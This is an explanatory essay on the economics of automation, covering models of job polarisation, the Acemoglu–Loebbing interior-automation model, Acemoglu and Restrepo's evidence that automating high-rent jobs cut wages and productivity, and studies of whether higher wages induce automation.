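In the model, a machine's net output falls as a task becomes more complex, because the firm must spend more on designing the machine. A worker's output falls with complexity only in tasks that need training. In those tasks, the worker spends a fraction σ/s of the available time on training, where σ is the task's complexity and s is the worker's ability to learn. If σ is 2 and s is 10, training takes a fifth of the time. In a task that needs no training, the worker spends all the available time producing.

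Machines have a larger advantage in tasks that people have to learn. If two tasks are equally complex, firms automate the one that needs more training. Slow learners mostly take jobs that need no training, and the fastest learners take jobs that are too complex for machines. Machines replace the people in between, whose work takes a moderate time to learn.

*Training Requirements, Automation, and Job Polarisation* (Feng and Graetz, 2020) attributes much of the polarisation of American jobs between 1980 and 2008 to training requirements and engineering complexity together. This explanation is close to the argument about semi-skilled work, and the American data fit it fairly well. Occupations that needed intermediate amounts of training lost employment share between 1971 and 2008. The training they required also fell, as it would if machines had taken over the parts that were hardest to learn.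 Feng and Graetz give the example of warehouses where software now organises the stock and workers follow its instructions on a handheld device.

In Feng and Graetz's model, a machine can do any task at a price, and the firm decides whether to pay it. The model also avoids a weakness of the routine-task account, whose list of tasks that machines cannot do keeps getting shorter. By 2015 machines could drive cars and do parts of legal research and medical diagnosis.

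### An example with three kinds of work

Acemoglu and Loebbing develop the economic explanation further. To illustrate their argument, the table gives invented costs for one unit each of the simple, middling and complex work that a firm needs.

| | Simple | Middling | Complex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker | $15 | $30 | $70 |
| Machine | $20 | $20 | $160 |
| Machine after its cost halves | $10 | $10 | $80 |

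At the original prices, the firm automates only the middling work and saves $10 a unit. The machine could do the simple work just as well, and people keep that work only because they do it for $15. They keep the complex work because a machine would cost more than twice as much as they do.

If the government sets a wage floor that raises the cost of every worker to at least $22, the machine becomes cheaper for simple work, and the firm automates that work as well. Halving the cost of machines has the same effect without a wage floor, because the machine then costs $10 for simple work and a worker costs $15. People still do the complex work, because a worker costs $70 and the machine costs $80.

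The example keeps wages fixed, but in a real labour market they could adjust. If a machine can do simple work for $10, people could keep the work by accepting $10. A wage floor above $19 would stop anyone from offering to work for $19 to undercut a machine that costs $20. In Acemoglu and Loebbing's model, cheaper machines can lower pay without causing unemployment, but a binding wage floor leaves the least skilled workers without jobs.

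If simple work were technically difficult to automate, and a machine for it cost $60, the wage floor would make no difference. Halving the machine's cost would only bring it to $30, still twice the cost of a worker. A real job at the bottom of the pay scale may have either kind of protection or both.

### The model of interior automation

Acemoglu and Loebbing replace the three kinds of work with a continuous range. They place tasks on a scale from 0, the simplest, to 1, the most complex, and place workers on a similar scale of skill. Machines may do any task. The cost of producing one unit of task x is

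- with a worker of skill s: w(s) ÷ a(s, x)
- with a machine: r ÷ m(x)

where w is the wage, r is the price of a unit of capital, and a and m are the amounts that the worker and the machine produce. Each task goes to the cheapest producer.

Under two assumptions, the automated tasks form a single unbroken block on the scale of task complexity. The block may lie at the bottom, in the middle or at the top. The first assumption is that more skilled workers have an advantage that grows with the complexity of the task, so without machines they would do the more complex work. The second is that, as tasks become more complex, a machine's productivity relative to any given worker may rise and then fall, but cannot fall and then rise again.

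As capital gets cheaper, firms first find it worthwhile to automate jobs between the bottom and top of the pay scale if two conditions hold. Near the bottom, a small increase in task complexity must raise the productivity of machines more than that of the least skilled workers. Near the top, it must raise the productivity of the most skilled workers more than that of machines. If machines are instead most productive relative to people in the simplest tasks, automation starts at the bottom.

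The simplest task stays with people as long as

w(0) ÷ a(0, 0) < r ÷ m(0)

For jobs in the middle of the pay scale to be automated before those at the bottom, the least skilled workers must cost less than machines per unit of output. This can be true because their wages are low or because machines are bad at their tasks. Autor stressed the second reason, and Acemoglu and Loebbing add the first, which they present as complementary to his.

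When capital gets cheaper, automation spreads from the middle to both simpler and more complex tasks. Some of the displaced workers move to tasks simpler than the automated ones and others to more complex ones, so employment polarises. Acemoglu and Loebbing link the moves to more complex tasks with evidence from Germany, where some firms retrained production workers for more technical jobs after installing robots.

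Wages also polarise. Workers at the edges of the automated range of jobs lose most relative to everyone else, and the relative loss shrinks further up or down the pay scale from that range. Cleaners may face more competition from former machine operators, but they still lose less than the operators do.

The pattern can reverse if machines keep getting cheaper. If machines' productivity relative to any worker's is higher in the simplest task than in the most complex one, automation eventually spreads to the bottom of the scale, and interior automation becomes low-skill automation. Further falls in the price of capital then push all workers towards more complex tasks and harm the lowest-paid most. The switch to low-skill automation happens sooner if low-skilled workers are scarce, because scarcity raises their wages. Automation stays in the interior, however cheap machines become, if machines'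 productivity relative to the least skilled workers' is higher in the most complex task than in the simplest, and the most skilled workers keep their advantage in the most complex task.

### When real wages fall and when they rise

Workers can lose ground relative to others without a fall in their real wages. In the model, real wages fall if the displacement effect is larger than the productivity effect, and the productivity effect depends on how much the economy already uses machines.

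For a small fall in the price of capital, the average wage rises by approximately

α ÷ (1 − α) × the percentage fall in the price

where α is the share of total income that goes to machines. Suppose the price falls by 10%. If machines receive 2% of income, the average wage rises by about 0.2%. If they receive 17%, it rises by about 2%.

In the model, a worker at the edge of the automated block has to accept a pay cut of about 10% to keep doing the same task, or move to another one. Losses are worst early in the process, when there is very little growth to make up for them, so workers near the edge end up with lower real wages. The same fall in price later brings larger gains because it makes production cheaper in many more tasks, and eventually it may raise everyone's pay.

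In 1950 the mathematician Norbert Wiener called the automatic machine "the precise economic equivalent of slave labor" and warned that anyone who competed with it would have to accept the consequences. In the model, his warning holds only for people whose strengths and weaknesses across tasks closely match those of machines. They would lose at any stage, because machines would be about as good at any other task they moved to. Such people may not exist, since a worker who is slower than a machine at welding may be far better at calming an angry customer.

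The rise in the average wage follows from assumptions that Acemoglu and Loebbing acknowledge are special. They assume that firms can buy as much capital as they like at the same price, that doubling all inputs doubles output, and that markets are competitive. If greater demand for machines raised their price, or if workers had been earning rents, the effect on wages could be worse.

### Does the middle really come first?

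When the prices of all machines fall at the same rate, firms first automate the tasks where a machine costs least relative to a worker. At the original prices in the three-part example, the ratio of machine cost to worker cost is 0.67 for middling work, 1.33 for simple work and 2.29 for complex work. Firms therefore automate jobs in the middle of the pay scale first, then those at the bottom, then those at the top.

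A change in what machines can do can change the order by itself. If a machine could do the simple work for $8, the ratio would be 0.53 and the jobs at the bottom would be automated first, despite their low pay. If a machine could do the complex work for $80, the ratio would be 1.14 and the jobs at the top would be automated before those at the bottom. Crushing rocks takes little training, but Feng and Graetz class it among the easiest tasks to engineer, so low wages may not prevent its automation for long.

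Firm size also matters. Acemoglu and Loebbing describe a 2024 model by Ales and coauthors in which a firm cannot buy a fraction of a machine. Firms producing at a small scale automate tasks of medium complexity, while those producing at a large scale, where this limit matters less, automate the simplest tasks.

The prices of different machines don't all fall together. Cheaper software makes it easier to automate bookkeeping but does little to automate mopping floors, and progress on one kind of machine could lead to earlier automation at either end of the pay scale. Autor did not expect polarisation to continue very far into the future, and in Acemoglu and Loebbing's AI scenario, automation moves further down the pay scale.

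Some historical evidence supports the idea that middle-paid jobs are automated first. Feng and Graetz cite research on American manufacturing between 1850 and 1880, when steam power was spreading. The share of artisans, who earned mid-level wages, fell relative to both lower-paid operators and higher-paid staff outside production. Electrification later reduced the demand for middle-paid work that required dexterity. Neither technology involved computers, so the general pattern may not depend on them. But artisans were skilled workers, so they are a poor example of semi-skilled work.

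Acemoglu and Loebbing's model also leaves out rents, since everyone in it earns a competitive wage. It can explain why a firm automates a $30 task before a $15 one, but not why a firm would target a job that pays more than others requiring the same ability.

### Fitting the model to American wages

To see whether the model could reproduce actual changes in pay, Acemoglu and Loebbing chose its numerical values to match US data. They started from the 1980 wage distribution and cut the price of capital by 79%, which is how far the real price of equipment and software had fallen by 2016. The table compares the resulting changes in wage gaps with earlier estimates of the effect of automation up to 2016–17. The percentages are approximate.

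| Change in relative wages due to automation | Estimate | Model |
|---|---|---|
| 30th percentile relative to the 10th | −2% | −1% |
| Median relative to the 30th percentile | +3% | +3% |
| 90th percentile relative to the median | +17% | +17% |

The worst-hit workers were at the 30th percentile of pay, with about 70% of workers earning more. Their wages fell only about 2% relative to those of people near the bottom, while workers at the 90th percentile made large gains and pulled far ahead of everyone below them. On these figures, automation did polarise wages, but it protected the lowest-paid only slightly.

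The close match is not an independent test of the model, because Acemoglu and Loebbing chose six of its values jointly to reproduce seven features of the data, including the three changes in the table. The estimates come from earlier work by Acemoglu and Restrepo, who measured each group's exposure to automation partly by how far it specialised in routine jobs (*Supplement to "Tasks, Automation, and the Rise in U.S. Wage Inequality"*, 2022). The technical explanation was therefore built into the data, so a good fit cannot show that low pay was what protected jobs at the bottom.

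The fitted values in fact give technology a very large role. The productivity of machines follows the formula

log m(x) = 100x − 310x²

which reaches its highest point at x = 0.16. At that point, machines are roughly 3,000 times as productive as they are in the simplest task, while the least skilled worker is equally productive in every task. The median wage in 1980, by comparison, was only about 1.8 times the wage at the 10th percentile. In this version of the model, the simplest tasks stay with people mainly because machines are so bad at them. Low pay makes a difference closer to the edge of the automated block, where machines and workers cost about the same.

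The results also depend on how easily firms can substitute one task for another, measured by the elasticity of substitution. Acemoglu and Loebbing took their value of 0.5 from research on individual firms. When they lowered only this value, to 0.3, the median wage fell by about 3% relative to the wage at the 30th percentile instead of rising by 3%, so the worst-hit group was higher up the pay scale.

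The model matches the level of wages less well. In the model, the median wage rises by about 35%, whereas the estimated effect of automation is near zero. Acemoglu and Loebbing suggest that the two differ because the estimates cover only newly automated tasks, while cheaper capital in the model also improves production in tasks that machines already do. The median wage actually rose by about 30% over the period, but more education and many other changes contributed to that.

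In simulations with the calibrated model, another 79% fall in the price of capital polarises wages again, but reaches further down the scale and widens inequality more than the first did. Raising the minimum wage from $10.35 to about $16 leads firms to automate more low-skill tasks. Pay rises by up to 10% at the bottom and falls by up to 5% at the top, and about 10% of all jobs disappear, all of them at the bottom. The size of the job losses depends on the assumption that labour markets are competitive, so that a firm has no reason to keep anyone who produces less than the minimum wage. An employer that had been paying workers less than they produced could afford the increase without cutting jobs.

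## Do firms single out jobs that pay more than the worker could earn elsewhere?

In *Automation and Rent Dissipation* (*Quarterly Journal of Economics*, May 2026), Acemoglu and Restrepo argue that, among the jobs a machine could do, firms prefer to automate those that pay workers more than they could earn elsewhere. They estimate that this has cancelled most of the productivity gains from automation in the United States since 1980. Acemoglu and Loebbing's model of interior automation leaves out this extra pay, known as worker rents.

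### How rents affect the decision to automate

The model sorts workers into groups, and everyone in a group has the same strengths and weaknesses across tasks. A worker's wage is

wage = w × μ

where w is the group's base wage, which its members earn in jobs that pay no rent, and μ is a multiplier of 1 or more that depends on the task. A worker who could earn $25 an hour elsewhere earns $35 in a job with a multiplier of 1.4. Everyone in the group would like the $35 job, but firms hire only as many people as they want at that wage, and the rest work for less.

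A supplement to the paper shows how efficiency wages could produce such a multiplier. Suppose that workers who shirk can earn a fraction e of the base wage on the side, and that the firm catches and fires a shirker with probability P. To make honest work worthwhile, the firm has to pay at least the base wage times

μ = 1 + e × (1 − P) ÷ P

If e is 0.4 and P is one half, the multiplier is 1.4. At a wage of $35, a shirker has an even chance of ending up with $45 or $25, which averages to the $35 an honest worker gets. If the firm could catch 80% of shirkers, it would need to pay only $27.50.

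When a machine for the task becomes available, the firm automates if

(w × μ) ÷ ψ ≥ c

where ψ is the worker's output per hour and c is the machine's cost per unit of output. The firm compares the machine with the full wage, including the rent. The table shows the result for the $35 worker at three machine costs.

| Machine's cost for an hour's work | Firm | Worker | Society |
|---|---|---|---|
| $40 | Keeps the worker | No change | No change |
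| $30 | Gains $5 | Loses $10 | Loses $5 |
| $20 | Gains $15 | Loses $10 | Gains $5 |

Automation is wasteful here whenever the machine costs between $25, which is what the worker could produce elsewhere, and the $35 wage.

### Why firms automate high-rent jobs first

Acemoglu and Restrepo assume that, within each group, new machines are as likely to suit low-rent jobs as high-rent ones and have the same advantage over people in both. This rules out the possibility that high-rent jobs disappear just because machines are better at them. In their model, firms still automate more of the high-rent jobs.

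Suppose new machines can do 400 jobs, of which 200 pay $25 an hour and 200 pay $35, and all the workers could earn $25 elsewhere. In both groups, machine costs are spread evenly between $20 and $40 an hour. Firms automate a job when the machine costs less than the worker, so they automate a quarter of the $25 jobs (50) and three quarters of the $35 jobs (150). Jobs that pay more than workers could earn elsewhere are therefore half of the jobs the machines could do, but three quarters of the jobs firms automate.

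In this example, firms save $1,250 an hour and workers lose $1,500, a net loss of $250 an hour. The net loss comes from the 100 high-rent jobs where the machine costs more than $25, while automating the other 100 jobs benefits society.

This result holds if inventions are neutral, but neutrality is not necessary. Firms can target high-rent jobs even if machines suit low-rent jobs better, as long as the difference is not too large.

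### What lost rents do to wages and productivity

The effect of automation on a group's average wage has three parts. If groups don't compete for each other's tasks, the percentage change is

(1/λ) × growth in output − (1/λ) × δ − (μ_A ÷ μ_G − 1) × δ

Here δ is the share of the group's work that firms automate, and λ measures how easily firms can substitute one task for another. The average rent multiplier is μ_A in the automated jobs and μ_G in all of the group's jobs. The first term is the productivity effect, the second is the displacement effect and the third is the loss of rents.

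Suppose automation raises output by 2% and takes over 5% of a group's work, in jobs whose multipliers were 35% above the group's average. With λ at 0.5, the value Acemoglu and Restrepo use, the productivity effect adds 4% to the group's average wage, while displacement subtracts 10% and lost rents another 1.75%, for a net fall of 7.75%.

Displaced workers compete for other groups' tasks and so pass on some of their losses to those groups. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that a group exposed to automation bears only about 40% of the displacement effect. But the group bears the whole loss of rents, because losing a well-paid job does not make its members any cheaper to hire for other work.

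Lost rents also lower productivity. A firm hires until another worker would add no more to output than the wage, so the last worker hired adds about $35 an hour at a firm that has to pay $35 and about $25 at a firm that pays $25. Moving someone from the first firm to the second therefore lowers output by about $10 an hour. Even before automation, the economy has too few people in high-rent jobs, and automating those jobs moves more people out. Improving a machine that already does a task does not directly cause this loss.

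In slides for a 2023 talk, Acemoglu and Restrepo gave a nineteenth-century example. The specialised tinsmiths who capped cans in canneries had a lot of bargaining power, which prompted James Cox to develop a mechanical capper. Canneries introduced it around 1870. The machine was less productive than the tinsmiths, but it replaced some of them because unorganised workers who earned no more than they could elsewhere were able to operate it. Cannery wages had clustered around a high level and a low one, and afterwards they clustered around a single level.

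### How to measure automation across 500 groups

To test the theory, Acemoglu and Restrepo divided American workers into 500 groups by education, sex, age, ethnicity and whether they were born in the United States. They compared each group's wages in the 1980 census with its wages in surveys from 2015 to 2017.

No data set records which tasks each group lost to machines, so they estimated this from three figures for each of 49 industries:

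- the share of the group that worked in the industry in 1980
- how heavily the group specialised in the industry's routine jobs, compared with other workers there
- the percentage fall in labour's share of the industry's income that was due to automation.

They classed an occupation as routine if it was in the top third for routine work. For the last figure, they looked at how labour's share changed in industries that made more use of robots, specialised software and dedicated machinery. These technologies explain about half of the differences between industries in how labour's share changed.

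Suppose half of a group worked in car making, where automation cut labour's share by 20%, and half in shops, where it cut labour's share by 2%. In car making the group was 1.5 times as concentrated in routine jobs as the average worker, and in shops it was average. The initial estimate of the share of its tasks the group lost is 0.5 × 1.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 1 × 2%, or 16%. Acemoglu and Restrepo then scale this down, to about 13% in this case, mainly because automating a high-rent job reduces labour's share by more than automating an ordinary one.

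By this measure, groups with postgraduate degrees lost few tasks between 1980 and 2016, while groups in the middle and lower middle of the pay scale lost 15% to 20%. When one group lost ten percentage points more of its tasks than another, its average wage fell by about 20% relative to the other's. That figure takes account of education, sex and the growth or decline of the industries the groups worked in.

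### The U-shaped pattern of wage losses

Displacement alone would have lowered average wages, even if workers had lost no rents. To test whether workers had lost rents, Acemoglu and Restrepo looked at who lost most within each group.

In their theory, the lowest-paid members of a group earn no rents, so their wages change only with the group's base wage. Better-paid members lose more because the jobs that paid them rents disappear. If machines cannot do some of the best-paid jobs, losses are smaller again at the very top, and a graph of wage changes from the lowest-paid to the highest-paid should look like a U.

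For every ten points of task displacement, wages from the 5th to the 40th percentile of a group fell by about 16%, and those from the 70th to the 90th fell by 25% to 30%. Losses stayed unusually large up to about the 95th percentile, but at the 99th they were similar to those at the bottom. These percentiles are positions within a group, so someone at the 80th percentile among people who left education after high school may be close to the middle of the national pay scale.

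Acemoglu and Restrepo treat the wage change at the 30th percentile as the change in the base wage. After accounting for other influences, they find that ten percentage points of displacement lowered the base wage by 15.3% and the average wage by a further 3.7%. They interpret the additional fall as lost rents, which implies that the automated jobs paid 37% more than these workers could earn elsewhere.

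Some of that 37% could have been compensation for unpleasant work. A 1977 survey asked American workers about their hours, comfort, security and autonomy. It also asked whether their work was meaningful and whether they would take a pay cut for better conditions. Removing the pay differences associated with job quality lowers the estimate to 28%. Both estimates are imprecise, with 95% confidence intervals of about 15% to 59% for the first and 6% to 50% for the second.

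The estimates also depend on treating the 30th percentile as the base. With the same controls, using the 40th percentile raises the 37% to 41%, while using the 20th lowers it to 19%, which is not statistically different from zero. Adjusting for job quality then lowers the 19% to 7%. The results are insensitive to this choice, as Acemoglu and Restrepo describe them, only without the control for how many of a group's members worked in manufacturing. Without that control, the 20th percentile gives 42% before adjusting for job quality and 26% after. Acemoglu and Restrepo consider the control conservative, since the loss of well-paid factory jobs is part of what they are trying to explain.

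The U-shape may help to explain why wage inequality among similar American workers without degrees levelled off and has fallen since the 1990s, while inequality among similar graduates has risen steadily since the 1980s. If automation removes the best-paid jobs open to people without degrees, it makes their wages more equal but leaves them further behind graduates.

### Did workers move out of high-rent jobs?

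For the second test, Acemoglu and Restrepo used four methods to estimate the rent in each type of job. They held these rents constant and checked whether groups exposed to automation moved from high-rent to low-rent jobs between 1980 and 2016.

| Measure of a job's rent | Estimated rent in automated jobs | After adjusting for job quality |
|---|---|---|
| Pay premium of the industry and occupation in 1980 | 39% | 37% |
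| Pay lost after a layoff | 20% | 19% |
| Rate of quitting for another job | 28% | Not applied |
| Rate of quitting into unemployment | 45% | Not applied |

The first measure compares the pay of similar people in different industries and occupations. The second uses data on 37,355 people who lost a job they had held for at least a year and later found another.

The last two rely on the idea that people rarely quit a job that pays a rent, because they would struggle to find another as good. Extra pay for danger should not reduce quitting in this way, since it only makes the job about as attractive as a safer one. Ten points of displacement moved people into jobs where the share of workers leaving for another employer each month was 0.15 percentage points higher. Across American jobs, pay is about 19% higher where this monthly quit rate is one percentage point lower, and Acemoglu and Restrepo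 used this relationship to convert quits into rents.

The 45% figure is less reliable because it relies on an extreme conversion rate. Quits into unemployment rose by only 0.03 points, and each point corresponds to a pay difference of 149%.

Based on all the evidence, Acemoglu and Restrepo settle on a central estimate of 35%. Their measures are very different, but the results all have the same sign. The two tests also give fairly similar estimates of the size of the rents, although one uses wages within groups and the other uses moves between jobs.

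A comparison of industries gives weaker support. In industries with a pay premium ten points higher, automation reduced labour's share by about four points more, or three points more after accounting for manufacturing. For the other three measures of rent, the link is no longer statistically significant at the 5% level after the same adjustment. Much of the pattern may therefore reflect the difference between factories and the rest of the economy, and other evidence is needed on whether high wages and unions themselves prompt automation.

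### The effect on inequality and productivity

Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that automation explains 52% of the rise in wage inequality between the 500 groups from 1980 to 2016. Lost rents account for 10 of these 52 percentage points, and the other 42 come from changes in demand for each group's labour. The estimate does not cover inequality within groups, such as the gap between a chief executive and other graduates of the same age.

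| Change, 1980–2016 | Automation without lost rents | Automation with lost rents | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average real wage | +4.5% | +0.5% | +29% |
| Men without a college degree | −2.4% | −8.0% | −6.5% |
| Women without a college degree | +2.4% | −2.2% | +10.6% |
| Productivity | +3.0% | +0.3% | +30–35% |

Productivity here means output relative to all the labour and capital used to produce it. Automation raised it by 3% by lowering costs, but the loss of high-rent jobs offset 2.7 points, or 90%, of that gain. If the rents in automated jobs were 20% instead of 35%, the loss would have offset about 60% of the gain, and if they were 50%, automation would have reduced productivity by about 0.5%. Automation still raised total output by 14%, but most of the increase went into making more equipment, and consumption rose by only about 0.5%.

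The 60–90% figure is less certain than the finding that workers lost rents. It depends on the assumption that automating a task cuts its cost by 30%. That estimate is for factory robots, but Acemoglu and Restrepo apply it to software and all other machinery because they lack separate figures. If the true saving were 60%, the gain would be about 6% and lost rents would cancel less than half of it. If the saving were 15%, lost rents would exceed the gain.

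The estimates have also changed. In their 2023 slides, Acemoglu and Restrepo put the rent in automated jobs at 50% and the effect on productivity at −0.7%, and attributed 60% of the changes in group wages to automation. Their 2024 working paper already had the current totals.

Other economists explain the rise in inequality differently. Katz (2025), in *Beyond the Race between Education and Technology*, emphasises that computers increased the demand for graduates while growth in their supply slowed. Automation could still have played a large role, since the same machines would probably have widened the gap less if more people had gone to college. Two causes can both be necessary for the same change, so the 52% does not mean that everything else explains only 48%.

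### Weak points in the evidence

The measure of task displacement assumes that firms automated only routine tasks, and that within an industry every group lost its routine tasks at the same rate. Acemoglu and Restrepo show that the results hold when they count the top 25% or 40% of occupations as routine instead of the top third. The estimate from the U-shape falls from 37% to 24% with the 25% cutoff and 29% with the 40% cutoff, but remains statistically significant. Both checks still assume that firms automated only routine work, so the measure would not count any nonroutine work they automated.

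Pay premiums may also reflect skill that the data do not capture. Two men of the same age and education can differ greatly in ability, and high-paying industries may hire the more able one. Acemoglu and Restrepo answer that the layoff data track the same person before and after losing a job, so a general difference in ability cannot explain the drop in pay. They also show that differences in ability would not produce the U-shape if automation left the ranking of workers within each group unchanged.

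The layoff data imply a rent of 20%, while the pay premiums imply 39%, which suggests that skill explains some of the premium. Calculating the pay premiums with the broader occupations used in the layoff data hardly changes the 39%. But layoffs may understate rents, because some people who lose a high-rent job find another one.

It is harder to explain why rents would not fall to prevent automation. If the worker in the example could earn only $25 elsewhere and the machine costs $30, both the firm and the worker would do better to agree on $28 than to automate. Acemoglu and Restrepo acknowledge that some bargaining models predict such an agreement. Their results require only that rents do not adjust enough to remove the inefficiency. Rents might not adjust that much because a national union contract may not allow an exception for one plant, and a firm that pays $35 to discourage shirking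 cannot safely cut the wage to $28.

They also point out that their two tests give similar estimates. The second test counts only moves between jobs, while the first would also pick up falling rents in jobs that survived. If automation had mainly forced workers to accept lower rents in the same jobs, the first estimate should have been much larger. The estimates are imprecise, however, so rents in surviving jobs may still have fallen somewhat.

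Research on individual firms is mixed. Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler (2026), in *AI Adoption and Firm Size*, found that Danish firms reduced hiring after adopting AI but wages did not respond, as expected if pay is rigid. Schreiner, in *Firm-level Technological Change and Skill Demand*, reports that firms in Norway and Hungary that adopted new technologies raised the pay premium for skilled workers. Premiums can therefore change with technology, although that study covers a premium that rose, not the rents of workers whom machines could replace.

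Rents can also shrink for reasons unrelated to machines. The Economic Policy Institute's *Unbalanced labor market power is what makes technology—including AI—threatening to workers* attributes slow wage growth to institutional changes, such as weaker unions and the erosion of the federal minimum wage, rather than to technology. Acemoglu and Restrepo find that the U-shape remains when they control for falling union membership by industry and for how many workers in each group earned the minimum wage or less in 1980. But their second test was not designed to detect a fall in pay within surviving jobs, so it cannot show how much pay workers who kept their jobs lost because unions weakened.

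The timing leaves some room for this alternative explanation. Between 60% and 80% of the lost rents date from 1980 to 1990, depending on the measure. Acemoglu and Restrepo suggest that firms automated the highest-rent jobs first and had fewer left to automate later. However, their industry data on labour's share begin in 1987, so they have to assume that the same industries were automating in the early 1980s. The estimate could therefore include the effects of anything else that eliminated well-paid jobs in those industries at the time.

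The wage data cannot show why firms automated high-rent jobs. The theory predicts that firms would choose these jobs even if inventions were neutral, meaning no better suited to high-rent jobs than to others, but the estimates neither depend on neutrality nor test it. Robots in the 1980s and 1990s were good at welding and painting, so well-paid factory workers might have been replaced first even if they had earned less. The evidence is fairly strong that automation removed jobs with rents, but weaker that firms singled them out because of the rents.

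### What this means for taxes and subsidies

If firms automate some jobs only to save on rents, a tax on automation could make society better off. In the example, the right tax would equal the rent of $10 an hour. A $30 machine would then cost the firm $40, so the firm would keep the $35 worker. A $20 machine would cost $30 with the tax, so the firm would still automate. That is the better outcome for society, because the machine costs less than the $25 the worker could earn elsewhere.

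Applying the same tax to every machine would do harm in other jobs. Suppose a worker earns $25 with no rent and a machine can do the job for $20. Automating the job would save society $5, but the tax would raise the machine's cost to $30, so the firm would not automate. The tax would also keep people in dangerous jobs where the extra $10 compensates them for the danger. In the MIT News article *Study*, Dizikes (2026) says the research does not imply that less automation is always better, and quotes Acemoglu's explanation of the problem: "You can reduce costs while reducing productivity."

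A subsidy for automation increases the waste in high-rent jobs. If a machine costs $38, the firm keeps a worker who is paid $35 but could earn $25 elsewhere. With a $5 subsidy, the firm pays $33 for the machine and automates, so society spends $38 to release labour worth $25. In a job without a rent, the firm bears the true cost of labour, so in the model there is no reason to tax or subsidise automation.

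Paying firms to employ people in high-rent jobs would in principle work better than taxing machines. A subsidy of $10 an hour would cut the cost of the $35 worker to $25, so the firm would automate only if the machine cost less than that. The firm would also hire more people for work that machines can't do, which a tax on machines would not make it do. But public money would go to jobs that already pay well, and workers might bargain for even higher rents if they knew the government would cover them.

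*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) makes a case for intervention that applies even when workers earn no more than they could elsewhere. In its model, laid-off workers spend less, which reduces demand for every firm's products. Each firm bears only a fraction of the damage its layoffs cause, so firms automate too much even if wages are free to fall. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's theory, by contrast, a large enough fall in wages would eliminate the waste from excessive automation.

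To base a tax or subsidy on rents, the government would need to know how large they are, which it cannot work out from pay figures alone. The averages for 500 groups do not give the rent in a particular job. The government could instead tax industries with high pay premiums and low quit rates, but the tax would also fall on firms there whose machines replace no high-rent jobs.

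## Do higher wages and stronger unions cause more automation?

If firms automate well-paid jobs because of the pay, a rise in wages should lead to more automation. The best studies find that it does, at least when the pay of less educated workers rises relative to that of graduates. The evidence on unions is more limited, and some of it suggests that stronger unions reduce automation.

### The idea of induced innovation

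In *The Theory of Wages* (1932), the economist John Hicks argued that when an input to production becomes more expensive, inventors look for ways to use less of it. Economists call this induced innovation. In 1962 the historian John Habakkuk used a similar idea to explain why nineteenth-century American manufacturers adopted labour-saving machines more eagerly than British manufacturers did. Land was plentiful in America, so factories had to pay enough to compete with farming.

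Higher wages give firms more reason to look for inventions that save labour. The economist W. E. G. Salter objected in 1960 that a firm wants to lower its total costs and doesn't care whether it saves a dollar on labour or on steel. That is true, but a labour-saving invention saves more dollars when wages are higher. A machine that saves an hour of work on each unit is worth $20 a unit when labour costs $20 an hour, and $25 when it costs $25. A machine that saves steel is worth the same at either wage.

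High wages can also make a fairly crude machine worth using, so inventors need to spend less on developing it. Allen (2016), in *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom*, argues that power looms came into use this way. Factory spinning made yarn cheap in the 1780s and increased the demand for hand-loom weavers, who from the late 1790s earned more than building labourers for about twenty years. William Horrocks's power loom of 1803 averaged only 35 passes of the shuttle a minute, compared with 65 for a good hand weaver, but it could compete because it ran for 12 to 14 hours a day and the women who operated it earned less than hand weavers. If hand weavers had earned less, the loom would have had to be faster to pay for itself. The timing fits Horrocks better than Edmund Cartwright, who did much of the work on his power loom in the late 1780s, when weavers earned about as much as labourers.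 Cartwright spent about £30,000 on the loom, which never became commercially viable.

Historians disagree about whether high wages explain Britain's early mechanisation. Allen argues that a shortage of spinners pushed up women's pay at the end of the seventeenth century, which made it worthwhile to develop the spinning jenny and the water frame. In a 2019 study of hand spinners' earnings, Jane Humphries and Benjamin Schneider found that pay was low and did not rise much before the machines arrived. They concluded that something else must have motivated mechanisation, but Allen has disputed their reading. Low pay would not rule out a cost motive, because hand spinning was so slow that even badly paid labour could make up a large part of the cost of yarn.

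### Why cause and effect are hard to separate

Comparing wages and machines across firms or countries cannot show whether higher wages cause automation, because automation also changes wages. If robots replace welders and welders' pay then falls, a researcher will find many robots where pay is low, even if firms bought them because pay was high. Other factors can raise both wages and automation. A productive firm may pay well and also buy good machines, and in a boom wages rise while firms have more money to invest.

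Researchers therefore look for changes in labour costs with causes unrelated to machines, such as a new law, a sudden change in immigration or a fall in birth rates decades earlier.

### Wages and automation patents

The most detailed study, *Induced Automation Innovation* (Hémous, Olsen and colleagues, 2024; published in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 2025), examines whether companies that invent machines develop more automation when their customers' labour costs rise.

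They first had to decide which patents counted as automation. Patent offices sort inventions into detailed technical categories. The researchers used the text of about 268,000 European machinery patent applications to calculate how often words such as "robot", "numerical control" or "labor" appeared in each category. They classed the roughly 5% of categories where these words were most common as automation, and applied this classification to patents worldwide. As a check, they found that American industries whose machinery relied more on automation patents moved away from routine tasks faster between 1980 and 1998.

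The researchers next estimated the wages that each company's customers paid. A company patents an invention mostly in countries where it expects to sell, so they used each company's machinery patents from 1971 to 1994 to weight each country by its importance as a market. They then applied these weights to manufacturing labour costs in 41 countries.

Suppose two German machine makers each have half of their market in Germany. The first has another 40% in the United States and 10% in France, while the second has 10% in the United States and 40% in France. If low-skill wages rise by 5% in the United States and nowhere else, the average low-skill wage paid by customers rises by about 2% for the first company and 0.5% for the second. The study tests whether the first company then patents more automation than the second. Because both companies are German, a German tax cut or recession cannot explain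 any difference between them.

The 3,236 companies in the sample filed just over half of the world's automation patents in machinery between 1997 and 2011, counting only inventions with patent applications in at least two countries. Low-skill workers here are people without a high school diploma or its equivalent, and high-skill workers have at least a college degree. The table shows the range of estimates for patents filed two years after a wage change.

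| Change in customers' labour costs | Automation patents | Other machinery patents |
|---|---|---|
| Low-skill wages rise by 1% | 2.2% to 5.3% more | 0.3% to 1.7% more |
| High-skill wages rise by 1% | 1.6% to 4.5% fewer | Between 1.5% fewer and 0.3% more |

Almost none of the estimates for other machinery patents are statistically different from zero. A general boom in foreign manufacturing is therefore unlikely to explain the result, since it would raise demand for machines of every kind.

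Higher pay for high-skill workers reduces automation because factories need engineers and technicians to program and maintain the machines. Higher pay for less educated workers increases automation by about the same amount, so a 1% rise in everyone's pay would change the number of automation patents very little. Automation depends on the pay of less educated workers relative to that of graduates.

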